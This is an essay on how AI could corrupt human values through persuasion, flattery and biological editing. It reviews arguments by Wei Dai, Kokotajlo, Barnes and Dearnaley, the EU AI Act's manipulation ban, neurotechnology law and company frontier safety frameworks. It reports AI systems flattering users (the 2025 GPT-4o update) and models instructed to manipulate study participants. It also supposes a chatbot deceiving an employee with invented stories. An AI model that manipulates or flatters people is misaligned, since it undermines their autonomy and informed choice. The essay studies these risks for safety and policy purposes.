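Wei Dai starts from two known weaknesses of machine learning. A model can do well on data like its training data but fail on different data, as an image classifier trained on daytime photographs might fail on ones taken at night. An attacker can also search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that a model gets badly wrong. Google DeepMind (2024) gives the example of a picture of a vase, subtly altered so that a model confidently labels it a cat.

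Wei Dai sees no reason to think that human value judgements are free of these weaknesses. People form their values in a narrow range of conditions. He suspects that their judgements may be close to random outside that range, and that an AI would be mistaken to treat those judgements as what people really want.

Even aligned AI could put people in unfamiliar situations. It might give them so much power so quickly that their moral ideas couldn't adapt in time. It might invent entertainment that one part of a person's mind finds irresistible, as some people already find video games and social media. If someone asked for help with a moral question, it might sincerely try to help but give them an extremely convincing argument that was wrong. Wei Dai accepts that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but he expects AI to speed up technology more than it speeds up people's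 understanding of how to handle it.

Even an AI that is only trying to find out what people want could favor options that look better to them than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that people judge most options accurately, but one in a million looks far better to them than it is. Someone choosing among ten options will almost never encounter one of these. An AI that searches ten million options for the most appealing will find about ten and probably rank them at the top. So a more thorough search makes this kind of mistake more likely. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) is about a similar danger, manipulation by systems whose designers never intended it.

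Experiments on vision provide some evidence for the analogy. Google DeepMind found that the alterations that fool image models also influence people's judgements. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk on the same effect, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) describes his fear that AI will one day generate video, sound and text aimed at a particular person's brain. But the experiments didn't test values, and a bias in how people see a picture is very different from a change in what they care about.

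### Whether careful reasoning would catch the errors

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, replied that the analogy is weaker than it seems. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgements to go badly wrong in strange conditions, but people can also reason slowly and notice when a situation is beyond their understanding. Explicit reasoning has worked far outside the conditions humans evolved in, whereas image models fail on pictures very close to the ones they trained on.

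Wei Dai agreed that, given time and friendly discussion, people might reason their way to the right answers, though perhaps only those who are especially good at it. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, because people feel confused when the two disagree. But both can be wrong in the same direction, for example when someone badly wants a conclusion to be true. He thinks this check often protects people from each other, although it failed against cults and Nazism. He doubts that it would hold against an AI that searched much harder for a persuasive argument.

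Shah's reply is most convincing for questions where mistakes lead to visible failures. Engineers can reason about bridges that nobody has built, partly because they have learned from bridges that collapsed. A bad moral argument can survive for centuries without any comparable failure. A company can also easily train an AI to produce philosophical arguments that people find persuasive, because it can ask people whether they are persuaded. But there is no agreed test for whether such an argument is correct.

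Another researcher accepted that people behave badly in some situations, and that manipulating values is much easier than deliberating well, but asked what the comparison with machine learning adds. Wei Dai answered that the comparison had made him trust human judgement much less. He had thought of human errors as similar to software bugs, which show up in rare cases, but now thought that people might judge sensibly only in a small range of situations. An AI that keeps asking people what they want will usually do well if errors are rare, but if the reliable range is small, the AI could take people outside it soon after it starts to change the world, and asking would no longer help much.

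### Whether values can be wrong by their own standards

If a model labels a vase as a cat, it is clearly wrong, because the object is still a vase. One participant asked how a person's values could be wrong in the same way, since those values are supposed to be the standard. The participant expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations rather than to choose at random. If an argument then produced a preference, it would probably have changed beliefs about the situations, and the underlying values might be unchanged.

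Wei Dai partly accepted this. He suggested that values apply to a person's mental picture of a situation, so the failure may be in that picture. Ineffective charities might be an example, because they appeal to the part of the mind that estimates how much good a donation does. He also thinks that a value with a deep philosophical justification, or one learned as a child in familiar situations, seems less arbitrary than one caused by a cosmic ray hitting someone's brain.

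Another argument, that the problem is either hopeless or already solved, leaves out the fact that people may recognize a mistake only later. It holds that if people can never identify the situations that mislead them, nobody can protect them, and that if they can, their values as a whole already include the correction, which an AI that understood them would respect. But a gambler may see on Monday the mistake he couldn't see on Saturday night, and an AI that asked him on Saturday would get the wrong answer.

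A person's value judgement can be wrong by her own standards if she would reject it under conditions she considers better, such as being rested, informed and unhurried. That is enough for Wei Dai's argument. This test doesn't settle every case, because two equally calm and well-informed discussions might lead the same person to different conclusions.

An aligned AI would know that people don't want their values corrupted, and might take care to avoid this. It would still have to ask them what they want in new situations, and the way it asks can influence the answer. If people could make digital copies of themselves, for instance, an AI might ask the voter from the earlier example whether each copy should have a vote, which she has never thought about. She may say yes if the AI begins with the copies' feelings, but no if it begins with a billionaire who makes a million copies. An AI that avoided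 all such questions could become unable to act, or settle for much worse options.

### Deliberate attacks and the advantage of simple values

Wei Dai also worries that people will use AI to change each other's values on purpose. If many AIs serve different owners, each owner could gain by changing other people's values to suit the owner, even if those people lose more than the owner gains.

He expects attack to be easier than defence. A developer training an AI to manipulate can check whether the target has accepted a value or started to behave differently, then reward whatever worked. To train a defender, the developer needs correctly labelled examples of manipulation and useful discussion, and people often disagree about the labels. Jones and Bergen discuss technical ways to classify arguments as rational or manipulative, but think it may take experiments to show how far the distinction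 can hold. A person could refuse all outside contact, including with people who might be passing on an AI's arguments, but she would lose the conversations that improve her moral views.

This drawback is much smaller for someone whose values are simple and fixed. If she is certain that all she wants is the greater glory of her god, she can tell her AI to block any message that might change her mind. Someone who cares about many things and isn't sure how to weigh them can't do this, because she needs to hear arguments. Wei Dai therefore expects people with simple values to have a large advantage in a contest of mutual manipulation.

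Suppose a closed group and an open group start at equal size, and each year 5% of the remaining open group (again an invented figure) converts to the closed group, which nobody leaves. After 14 years, the open group will have lost about half its members, although neither side has argued better by any standard except winning converts.

The advantage may be smaller in practice. A group that is certain of its values still needs facts, and it may make bad decisions about medicine or trade if it blocks too much information. AIs might also negotiate a truce on behalf of their owners. Wei Dai considers this possible, but thinks the terms would reflect each side's bargaining power and so would still favour people who are easy to defend.

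### Forecasts of persuasion tools

Wei Dai did not say when AI would become persuasive enough for this. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too. He thought society's ability to work out what is true would probably get worse, though not massively.

Kokotajlo's list of possible tools includes better analysis of audiences, recommendation feeds, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise one person on how to persuade another. It also includes drugs that make people more suggestible, and inputs that reliably make a target adopt a belief or even switch sides. He thought these last inputs would probably work only on AIs, because an attacker can steal a copy of an AI and experiment on it millions of times. Nobody can copy a person and experiment on them this way, which is a good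 reason to doubt the more extreme versions of Wei Dai's analogy. Still, an AI can learn a lot from millions of conversations with similar people.

Small improvements could matter because they compound as ideas spread from person to person. If better analysis makes an ideology's messages spread 10% faster than a rival's in each round of sharing, its reach relative to the rival's will grow about elevenfold after 25 rounds. Larger movements would also have more money and data to improve their tools. Kokotajlo therefore expected fewer, stronger ideologies with fewer internal splits. He thought it unlikely that the truth would win more often if all sides had good tools. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would be more important than AI alignment as usually understood.

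Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, made more specific forecasts in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She estimated the chance that each of three abilities would be technically possible at least a year before AI could do long-term strategic planning. She assumed that someone would spend about $100 million on developing these abilities, in addition to general progress in AI, and called her numbers "very made-up".

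| Ability | What would count | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | After talking to an AI that they know may be lying, about half of people trust it more than other sources for the next few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months, about half of users are emotionally attached to an AI that influences their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | About half of users expect an AI to be more reliable than their friends on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news | 30% |

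Barnes thought that the main limit on persuasion was the supply of personal attention. Canvassers and advertisers get minutes with each person, while a partner gets years. An AI could supply that much time cheaply, and its developer could also pay people to have practice conversations with it. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations, more than 500 times as many as Hackenburg and colleagues used to train their reward model.

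She also gave reasons for doubt. Evolution should have made people hard to manipulate, because those who were easily exploited would have done badly. The CIA's MKUltra programme tried to develop methods of mind control, with little success. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017, although both parties were trying hard to persuade them. Overall, she judged the threat to be perhaps a tenth as large as that from more standard alignment failures.

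Later evidence supports parts of these forecasts. Barnes predicted that training on customer feedback would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, and OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, fits that prediction well. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which flattery weakened people's preference for advice from friends and family, is consistent with the AI assistant she described. None of the experiments described earlier met her standard for highly competent persuasion. The AI Security Institute reports little evidence so far that anyone is using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale.

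Barnes came to think that she had focused too much on whether persuasive AI would arrive before AI that pursues power strategically. She suggested that the bigger danger may come after people have solved alignment in a narrow sense, if they are still not good enough at philosophy to stop persuasion from distorting how they reflect on what they want.

### When human nature can be edited

Dearnaley also starts by assuming that people have built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and that it is aligned and keeps studying people to understand their values better.

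He divides human values into a cultural part, which varies and changes, and an inherited part, which nearly everyone shares. The inherited part includes hunger, a sense of fairness, a liking for flowers and a wish for others' approval. In his view, it now pulls cultures back when they stray too far. He notes that a few religious groups suppressed their members' sex drive so successfully that they almost died out.

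Superintelligence could weaken this pull. Dearnaley expects persuasion to act first, as soon as superintelligence exists, because it requires no advances in biology. Genetic engineering, brain implants and drugs for every human drive would follow within a few decades at most. That timeline may be optimistic for inherited traits, since even universal embryo selection would take about 50 years to reach half the adult population.

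Dearnaley compares AI that follows people's values, once people can edit themselves, to a self-driving car that steers by a weather vane attached to its own front. The car's movement affects the vane, which then affects the steering. Similarly, AI changes the society in which people form their values, those values change, and AI pursues the new ones.

An AI would normally resist a change to its own goals. If it wants to protect forests, it can foresee that a version of itself that doesn't care about forests will protect fewer of them. But an AI whose goal is to satisfy human values, whatever they are, has no such reason to resist a change in those values. Its goal stays the same, as the goal of dressing fashionably stays the same when fashions change. The AI might even achieve its goal more fully if people came to want things that are easier to provide.

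The early changes could be attractive. Dearnaley gives the example of psychopathy, which he takes to affect 2% to 4% of people. He assumes for the sake of argument that its causes are mostly genetic, as some psychologists believe, and that parents can have the relevant genes edited soon after birth. The other 96% to 98% of people would probably support this, and he thinks he would too, with some unease. But within a few generations, nobody would hold the values of people with psychopathy, and the AI would be taking its instructions from a population with different values.

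Another example is the ability to see enemies as less than human, which makes it easier to kill them. A country that gave up this ability alone might lose its next war, so Dearnaley suggests an edit that would let people dehumanise only groups that have dehumanised others first. He uses these cases to show that forbidding all change would have a drawback.

Dearnaley worries that the process might continue. Each generation could approve the next edit after careful thought, but after many edits, society could still end up with values the first generation would completely reject. This is a form of value drift. He guesses that the chance of something like it is roughly 50%, but his argument doesn't depend on the number.

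### A small model of drift

A simple calculation with illustrative figures shows why the inherited pull matters. It represents a society's values as a point on a line, starting at zero. Each step adds a random change of typical size s, equally likely to go in either direction. The changes partly cancel out, so the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, reaching 10s after 100 steps.

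Now suppose that inherited traits pull the society 10% of the way back to zero at each step, before the next random change. This leaves 90% of the distance, so the squared distance falls to 81% of its previous value. The random change then adds s² on average. In the long run, the average squared distance V satisfies V = 0.81V + s², so V = s²/0.19 and the typical distance levels off at about 2.3s.

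The last row of the table covers a case closer to Dearnaley's scenario. Inherited traits still exert the 10% pull, but people also edit those traits, so the point that the traits pull towards moves 10% of the way to the society's current values at each step.

| Pull towards inherited traits | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2s | 10s | 32s |
| 1% a step | 3.0s | 6.6s | 7.1s |
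| 10% a step | 2.2s | 2.3s | 2.3s |
| 10% a step, with traits edited to follow | 2.3s | 5.3s | 16s |

If the traits don't change, even a weak pull toward them keeps a society's values within a fixed range. Editing the traits removes that limit, but it makes almost no difference over the first ten steps, so people could easily conclude that it was safe.

Slowing the changes down, unlike adding a pull, only delays the drift. With no pull and steps half as large, the society still reaches a distance of 10s, but after 400 steps instead of 100. Dearnaley makes this point against the idea that AI should follow an average of people's values over recent years. To prevent unlimited drift, something has to pull values back towards a fixed point or region.

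He tentatively proposes such an anchor, giving weight only to inherited values of a kind that could have evolved in an intelligent species with Stone Age technology. This would rule out most edits but permit some, including his change to how people treat enemies if it made people better able to survive. But designers would have to build the anchor into the AI's permanent goal, so people today would have a veto over their descendants.

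A steady push is more dangerous than random change. If an AI's slight preference for wants that are easy to satisfy, for example, moves the society an extra 0.1s in the same direction at every step, the push adds 10s after 100 steps and 100s after 1,000. With a fixed 10% pull, the push never adds more than s.

Variety between societies also limits overall drift. If 100 cultures drift independently by the same amount, their average typically moves only a tenth as far. Dearnaley expects global communication to make cultures more alike, and a single AI adviser used everywhere could do the same much faster.

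The model's main weakness is that nobody has measured the pull. The heritability figures from twin studies don't measure it, because they describe differences between people, while Dearnaley's argument is about what people have in common. Real changes in values also aren't purely random. Roman society accepted slavery and modern societies reject it, which looks more like progress than drift. If most changes happen for good reasons, a large distance from today's values might not be bad.

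### Whether a wise AI would prevent it

In the 2026 discussion of Dearnaley's argument, several people doubted that an aligned superintelligence would let this happen. One said it would know that people are unsure what they want and wouldn't just accept whatever they currently favoured. Another argued that it could at least cure many diseases, stop people from building another superintelligence, and switch itself off. They added that if this would be better than unlimited drift, a superintelligence should be able to find something even better.

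Dearnaley assumes that the AI would study people's values thoroughly rather than rely only on what people say they value. But such a study would have to include recent changes in those values, just as a company that does good market research doesn't keep selling the products of 50 years ago. If the AI gave special weight to the values of the society that first built it, it would impose a form of value lock-in. He accepts that designers can probably solve the problem if they think about it before they finalize the AI's goals.

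So the disagreement is largely about what "aligned" means. An AI that serves people's current wishes could accept every step, while one that gives weight to what earlier generations would have accepted on reflection could refuse some of them. Which kind companies would build is a separate question. In a comment on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, one reader argues that markets and governments will use only the parts of alignment research that serve their own purposes. If that is right, a company whose AI refused popular edits would lose customers to one whose AI helped. The proposal to switch the AI off is also incomplete, since people would still know how to edit themselves.

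### Whether people would protect their deepest values

Another critic distinguished what people want for its own sake from what they want as a means to something else. The critic argued that learning new facts should change what people want as a means, but that a sensible person would not give up what she ultimately cares about. People would therefore see that drift in their deepest values was bad and refuse it. An aligned superintelligence would, in the critic's view, fix those values in place at once, and this would do people no disservice.

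Dearnaley answered that human goals don't divide so neatly. Many people have never considered which of their aims are ultimate, and some deliberately try to change what they want. He mentioned users of appetite drugs, but the critic replied that these users are only pursuing goals they already have, such as living longer. That seems right, but Dearnaley's other example is better. Many religious people want to become better believers, and want this for its own sake, so one of their deepest values is to have different values.

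The objection is even weaker across generations, because an embryo has no values to protect. Parents who edited a child's capacity for guilt or loyalty could keep their own deepest values and still produce an adult who doesn't share them.

Someone else suggested that values change mainly when people discover inconsistencies in them or face new practical pressures, so change would slow as these were resolved. Dearnaley replied that values also change through fashion, and that editing could make a fashion permanent. His example is a society that decides, for no very good reason, that everyone should love blue cheese. Today, people who find it disgusting would lose interest when the fashion passed. With gene editing, they could make themselves love it and pass the taste on to their children.

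### When people are persuaded to choose biological change

The blue cheese example combines the two routes, since social pressure makes people want an edit and biology makes the result last. Kokotajlo imagined a cruder combination, in which someone slips a mild drug into a dinner guest's drink and then, coached by an AI, asks the guest for something. That would be assault, and it would be hard to repeat with millions of people. Persuading people to choose a change themselves would be legal in many cases and far easier to do on a large scale.

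Persuasion that fades can have permanent results if it leads to an irreversible choice. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 15% of the AI's effect on attitudes remained after ten months. If embryo editing were safe and cheap, and a year of enthusiastic advice from chatbots raised the share of parents who chose a certain edit from 5% to 10%, a country with 600,000 births a year would have 30,000 extra children with the edit. They would still have it after the enthusiasm passed and the share fell back, and many of them would pass it on.

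Some parents would have strong reasons to listen. Barnes cites surveys from 2016 in which about 25% of people in the UK and 40% in the US said they would be unhappy or upset if their child married a supporter of the opposing party. No edit can make a child conservative or socialist, but these parents might be interested in one that made children more loyal to their family or less drawn to new ideas. Such an edit would also help the parents' own teaching last.

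A drug that made people calmer and more trusting could help many patients with anxiety, but it could also make them easier to persuade. Unlike an inherited genetic edit, a drug can be stopped, but a patient who feels content and trusts the chatbot that recommended it may see no reason to stop.

Each person in these examples agrees to the change, so a rule that requires only consent would allow every one of these changes. A ten-month wait before any irreversible procedure would let most of the effect of a single conversation fade, but it would help much less if the person talked to the same chatbot every day while she waited.

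## How laws and company safety policies treat the two routes

A surgeon needs a patient's consent to put electrodes in their brain, and a regulator usually has to approve the device. A company can usually change the instructions of a chatbot with a billion users without the users' consent or a regulator's approval. Governments began to regulate medicine long before chatbots existed, which explains part of the difference. But many people also believe that acting directly on someone's brain is worse than persuading them, even if the result is the same.

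### Whether it matters how a mind is changed

The philosopher Neil Levy rejects that belief. In *St Cross Seminar* (2016), he defends a "parity principle", which holds that only the effect on the person matters morally, not the means of changing their mind.

He argues in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* that minds extend beyond the skull. A man with memory loss might rely on a notebook as other people rely on their memories, so tearing out its pages would be much like damaging his brain. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the version of the principle that depends on this claim, but keeps a modified form of a weaker version that doesn't. Under the weaker version, if a change to the brain is objectionable because it involves secrecy or loss of control, a change caused by words is just as objectionable when it involves the same thing.

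The legal scholars Jan-Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel take the opposite view. They argue that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities, so she has less control over the result and it reflects less of who she is. But they think manipulation by words can also be harmful. Douglas and Forsberg explain in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (2021) that Bublitz and Merkel want the law to recognise a right to mental self-determination, which would include freedom from mental manipulation.

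Suppose a company wants a new employee to be loyal to his manager. In one version, the manager secretly puts a pill in the employee's coffee every morning. In the other, a chatbot posing as a colleague spends months telling him invented stories about the manager's kindness. Either way, the employee turns down a better job and works unpaid at weekends.

On Levy's principle, the pill and the chatbot's stories are equally wrong if they affect the employee in the same way. Bublitz and Merkel would say the pill is worse, because the employee could have asked another colleague whether the stories were true, but no amount of thinking would have protected him from the pill. Levy replies that influence can pass through a person's psychology and still leave him with just as little control. The employee may have reasoned carefully, but he was reasoning from information the chatbot had chosen.

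If he learns that the stories were false, he loses his reasons for being loyal, though some of the feeling may remain. He has no false belief to correct if he finds out about the pill, but he can stop drinking the coffee. Which change is easier to undo depends on the particular drug and lies, and this supports Levy on the moral question.

Levy also thinks the distinction is useless as a rule of thumb, because for the foreseeable future indirect influence threatens people's autonomy more often and more deeply than direct intervention does. This is less convincing as advice to legislators, because a ban on secretly drugging people prevents almost nothing worthwhile, while a ban on influencing people with words would prevent teaching and journalism. A law about words therefore needs extra conditions to pick out the harmful cases, even if the deceived employee was wronged as much as the drugged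 one.

### The EU ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission explains how it interprets each of these conditions in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how the Act is interpreted.

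First, the system must use a technique that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness, for example by flashing an image too briefly for her to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine her free choice, often by exploiting a psychological weakness. Deceptive techniques give her false or misleading information.

Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because they earn approval during reinforcement learning from human feedback, much as chatbots learn to flatter. But it excludes incidental manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions, and it generally excludes ordinary factual errors by chatbots.

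Second, the technique must aim to materially distort behaviour, or have that effect. The Commission takes this to mean substantial influence that goes beyond lawful persuasion. Lawful persuasion is open about its aims and gives people accurate information that they can evaluate. An app that teaches a language with subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if its users understand and agree to this. But the Commission also cites a consumer-law ruling that accurate information can mislead because of how it is presented, so the chatbot's true but one-sided case for the meat tax might still count as misleading.

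Third, the distortion must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider how the technique would affect an average member of the group, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation is personalised. They can act before the technique has worked, as long as it is likely to work.

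Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and can fall on someone other than the user. Long-lasting or irreversible harm usually qualifies, but short-lived harm may not unless it happens often.

The table applies these conditions to two of the Commission's examples and three cases from the experiments described earlier. The last three results are predictions, and a court might disagree with them.

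| Case | Technique | Distorted decision | Significant harm | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot imitates a relative's voice to get money | Deceptive | Yes | Financial | Yes |
| Wellbeing chatbot exploits weaknesses and pushes users to exercise without rest or water | Manipulative | Yes | Physical | Yes, even if unintended |
| Chatbot secretly argues about economic policy | Arguably deceptive | Small average shift in opinion | None shown | Probably not |
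| Biased writing assistant | Arguably deceptive | Opinions shift, with no decision measured | None shown | Probably not |
| Flattering chatbot makes users less willing to apologise | Unclear | Possibly | Hard to prove | Probably not |

A second ban, in Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to their age, disability or social and economic situation. It requires significant harm, but it doesn't require that the system appreciably impair people's ability to make informed decisions, since the Commission reasons that these people are already less able to protect themselves.

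Developers cannot avoid the bans by releasing a model as open source. This matters because the British study found that small open models can rival commercial ones at persuasion. Authorities would still have to find whoever was using such a model. Companies that violate the bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission thinks the bans should be narrow, partly because the penalties are so high.

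### Slow changes and small effects

A change in someone's values is not itself one of the listed harms. The Commission mentions influence on "value- and opinion-formation" when describing subliminal techniques, and it warns that exploitative design could shape children's values. Even in those cases, the ban applies only if significant harm is likely.

A voter whose chatbot has planned her meals for two years might gradually come to care less about animals if it recommends the meat dishes that other users liked. The chatbot has told her nothing false, and no one designed it to change her mind. She couldn't name a decision it distorted, and she is no poorer or less healthy. Given her new values, she may not think anything bad has happened.

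Recital 29, one of the Act's explanatory passages, includes harms "accumulated over time". This could help someone who becomes seriously depressed after months of growing dependence on a companion chatbot. It doesn't help the voter, because even months or years of influence must lead to a harm that the law recognises.

Small effects on very many people are also hard to fit under the ban. The Commission counts the number of people affected as one sign that harm is significant, but adds that the effect on each individual must be material and significant. If a company with a billion users repeated Kalla's hidden persuasion in one direction, it might swing a close referendum. But nobody could tell whose minds the chatbot had changed, and it would be difficult to show that any one of those people had suffered significant harm.

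Legislators could drop the harm condition, but a ban might then cover a lot of harmless advertising and some good teaching. If the effects are slow or widespread, it makes more sense to require companies to look for them before releasing a model.

### The code of practice for the most advanced models

The EU partly does this through the AI Act, which legally requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The code of practice that spells out how to fulfil this duty is optional. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call it "a voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced in *AI Act Documents*.

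CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that companies must develop scenarios for how each risk could lead to real-world harm. If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce and reassess it until it is acceptable.

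The code's definition of harmful manipulation fits mass persuasion better than the ban does. It covers the strategic distortion of people's beliefs as well as their behaviour, and specifically mentions large populations, conversations with many turns, and influence that people can't reasonably detect. A plan to shift a billion users' opinions by one point would fit the definition well, but the voter's recipes would not because there was no strategy behind them.

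The code's weakness is that it lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, within what the EU's AI Office will allow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the whole code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it has to show another way that it meets its legal duties.

### Brain interfaces under the AI Act

The ban on manipulative techniques can also apply to the biological route. Recital 29 mentions machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality because they could allow more control over the stimuli a person receives. The Commission's guidelines mention "dream-hacking" and "brain spyware", although these are still mostly speculative.

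The Commission's main example is a computer game played with a headset that detects brain activity. An AI system could secretly train a player's brain to reveal private information, such as bank details. The ban would apply if this caused significant harm. A safe game that respected players' privacy and autonomy would remain legal, as would medical treatment that follows the law and medical standards, including those on consent.

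This example is about extracting information from a brain rather than changing what the player wants, and the same is true of much other regulation. Elizalde Carranza, a legal scholar, examines four of the Act's bans that might apply to neurotechnology. Three concern judgements about people: predicting crimes, recognising emotions at work or school, and sorting people by sensitive characteristics. Only the ban on subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques is about influencing people.

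The Act also covers only AI systems. It would cover a brain implant that used AI to adjust its stimulation, but not a drug, even one designed by AI. If AI contributes to the biological route mainly by speeding up research, which seems likely, most of the resulting products will fall under medical law instead.

### Rules on neurotechnology

UNESCO's member states adopted the first global standard on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for informed consent and protection of brain data. It advises against non-medical use by children and young people, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. It calls on governments to regulate products that might influence behaviour or encourage addiction. Like other UNESCO recommendations, it is not legally binding, but governments are supposed to report on what they do about it.

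Chile's protection of brain activity is binding. In 2021 it became the first country to add brain activity to its constitution, which now requires the law to protect that activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who promoted the change, bought an Emotiv headset, which records electrical activity from the scalp. He complained that the American company kept his brain data and that he couldn't export it without paying for a better licence. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product.

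The ruling showed that someone could use the protection against a foreign company. But the case concerned information that a device had recorded, so it did not settle how Chilean courts would treat a device that changed a person's mood or desires. The constitution's reference to brain activity itself would give the courts a basis for applying the protection there too.

In the United States, Colorado and California amended their privacy laws, which govern how companies handle personal information, to cover neural data in 2024. Colorado treats neural data as sensitive only if a company uses or intends to use it to identify someone. California's definition is broader and includes signals from nerves outside the brain, but excludes anything a company infers from non-neural sources.

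That exclusion is hard to defend on Levy's principle. Two years of conversations with a chatbot would probably reveal far more about what a person values than an hour with a headset. The company running the chatbot could also use what it had learned to influence that person in the next conversation, while most headsets can only record.

The strictest binding rules on changing brain activity are about medical safety. The EU's medical device law covers brain stimulators sold for non-medical purposes, such as improving concentration, and since 2022 the EU has put them in its highest risk class. But the law describes these stimulators as using electrical currents or magnetic or electromagnetic fields. Ultrasound is a mechanical vibration, so a non-medical ultrasound stimulator may fall outside that description.

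The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention forbids any intervention that aims to alter the genome of a person's descendants. It binds only the countries that have ratified it, which do not include Britain or Germany. In the United States, Congress has for years used spending laws to stop the FDA from considering trials of such changes.

| Rule | Binding? | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation | No | Recording and changing brain activity |
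| Chile's constitution | Yes | Brain activity and information from it |
| Colorado and California privacy laws | Yes | Data from the nervous system |
| EU rules on non-medical brain stimulators | Yes | Electrical and magnetic stimulation |
| Oviedo Convention | In countries that have ratified it | Inherited genetic changes |

Medical regulators mainly ask whether a product is safe and works as intended. If a calming drug also made patients more trusting, a regulator might count this as a side effect or as part of the benefit, but would be unlikely to consider what might happen if millions of people took the drug and then talked to the same chatbot.

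### Which risks AI companies test for

AI companies also have their own rules. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 for managing risks from more capable models. Most of these efforts are still voluntary. The frameworks typically set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do if a model reaches one. Companies disagree about whether persuasion should have a threshold.

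OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed it along with cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. At the highest risk level, a model would be able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI rated GPT-4o and its later model o1 "medium", the second-lowest of four levels. In one test, people compared the models' arguments with human replies from a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds. The models did better than roughly 80% to 90% of the human replies.

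In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, saying it did not meet the company's new criteria. These require a risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

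Persuasion fits these criteria badly, partly because of flaws in the criteria themselves. A hidden campaign could decide an election without killing anyone or causing measurable economic damage. A slow change in values might be impossible to remedy even though it isn't immediate, and the simple model of drift described earlier suggests that its first steps would give little warning. A company that waited for proof that the change was permanent would probably act too late. OpenAI still has to assess harmful manipulation because it signed the EU code, but it does not have to publish everything it finds.

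By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the April 2026 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

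Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models that reach this level, because it expects the harm to develop more slowly than in its other scenarios and society to be able to defend itself. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy rests on similar reasoning. Both companies therefore expect manipulation to leave time for a response, but only Google DeepMind still tests for it under its framework.

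The threshold covers only deliberate misuse, so it excludes unintended sycophancy. Google DeepMind has also created lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe, though none for manipulation. When the company decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider that other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would lower the standard for the others.

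*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises nine Google DeepMind studies that tested for manipulation, with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked with a model explicitly instructed to manipulate them, others talked with a model given a goal but no such instructions, and a comparison group used no AI. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, the topics were public policy, finance and health, and some decisions had real stakes. In finance, for instance, participants made choices in a simulated investment scenario.

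The researchers separately measured how often the model tried to manipulate people and how often it succeeded. It used manipulative tactics most often when instructed to. It was least effective on health, where the researchers tracked which dietary supplements people preferred. Success on one topic did not predict success on another, so a company can't test a model on investments and assume the result applies to elections.

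These studies are more useful for judging harm than most persuasion experiments because they measured choices as well as opinions. But they measured both soon after the conversation, so they could miss changes that develop over months, and King cautions that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour elsewhere. The company is still working out how to ethically test conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. We would learn the most about values from those conversations.

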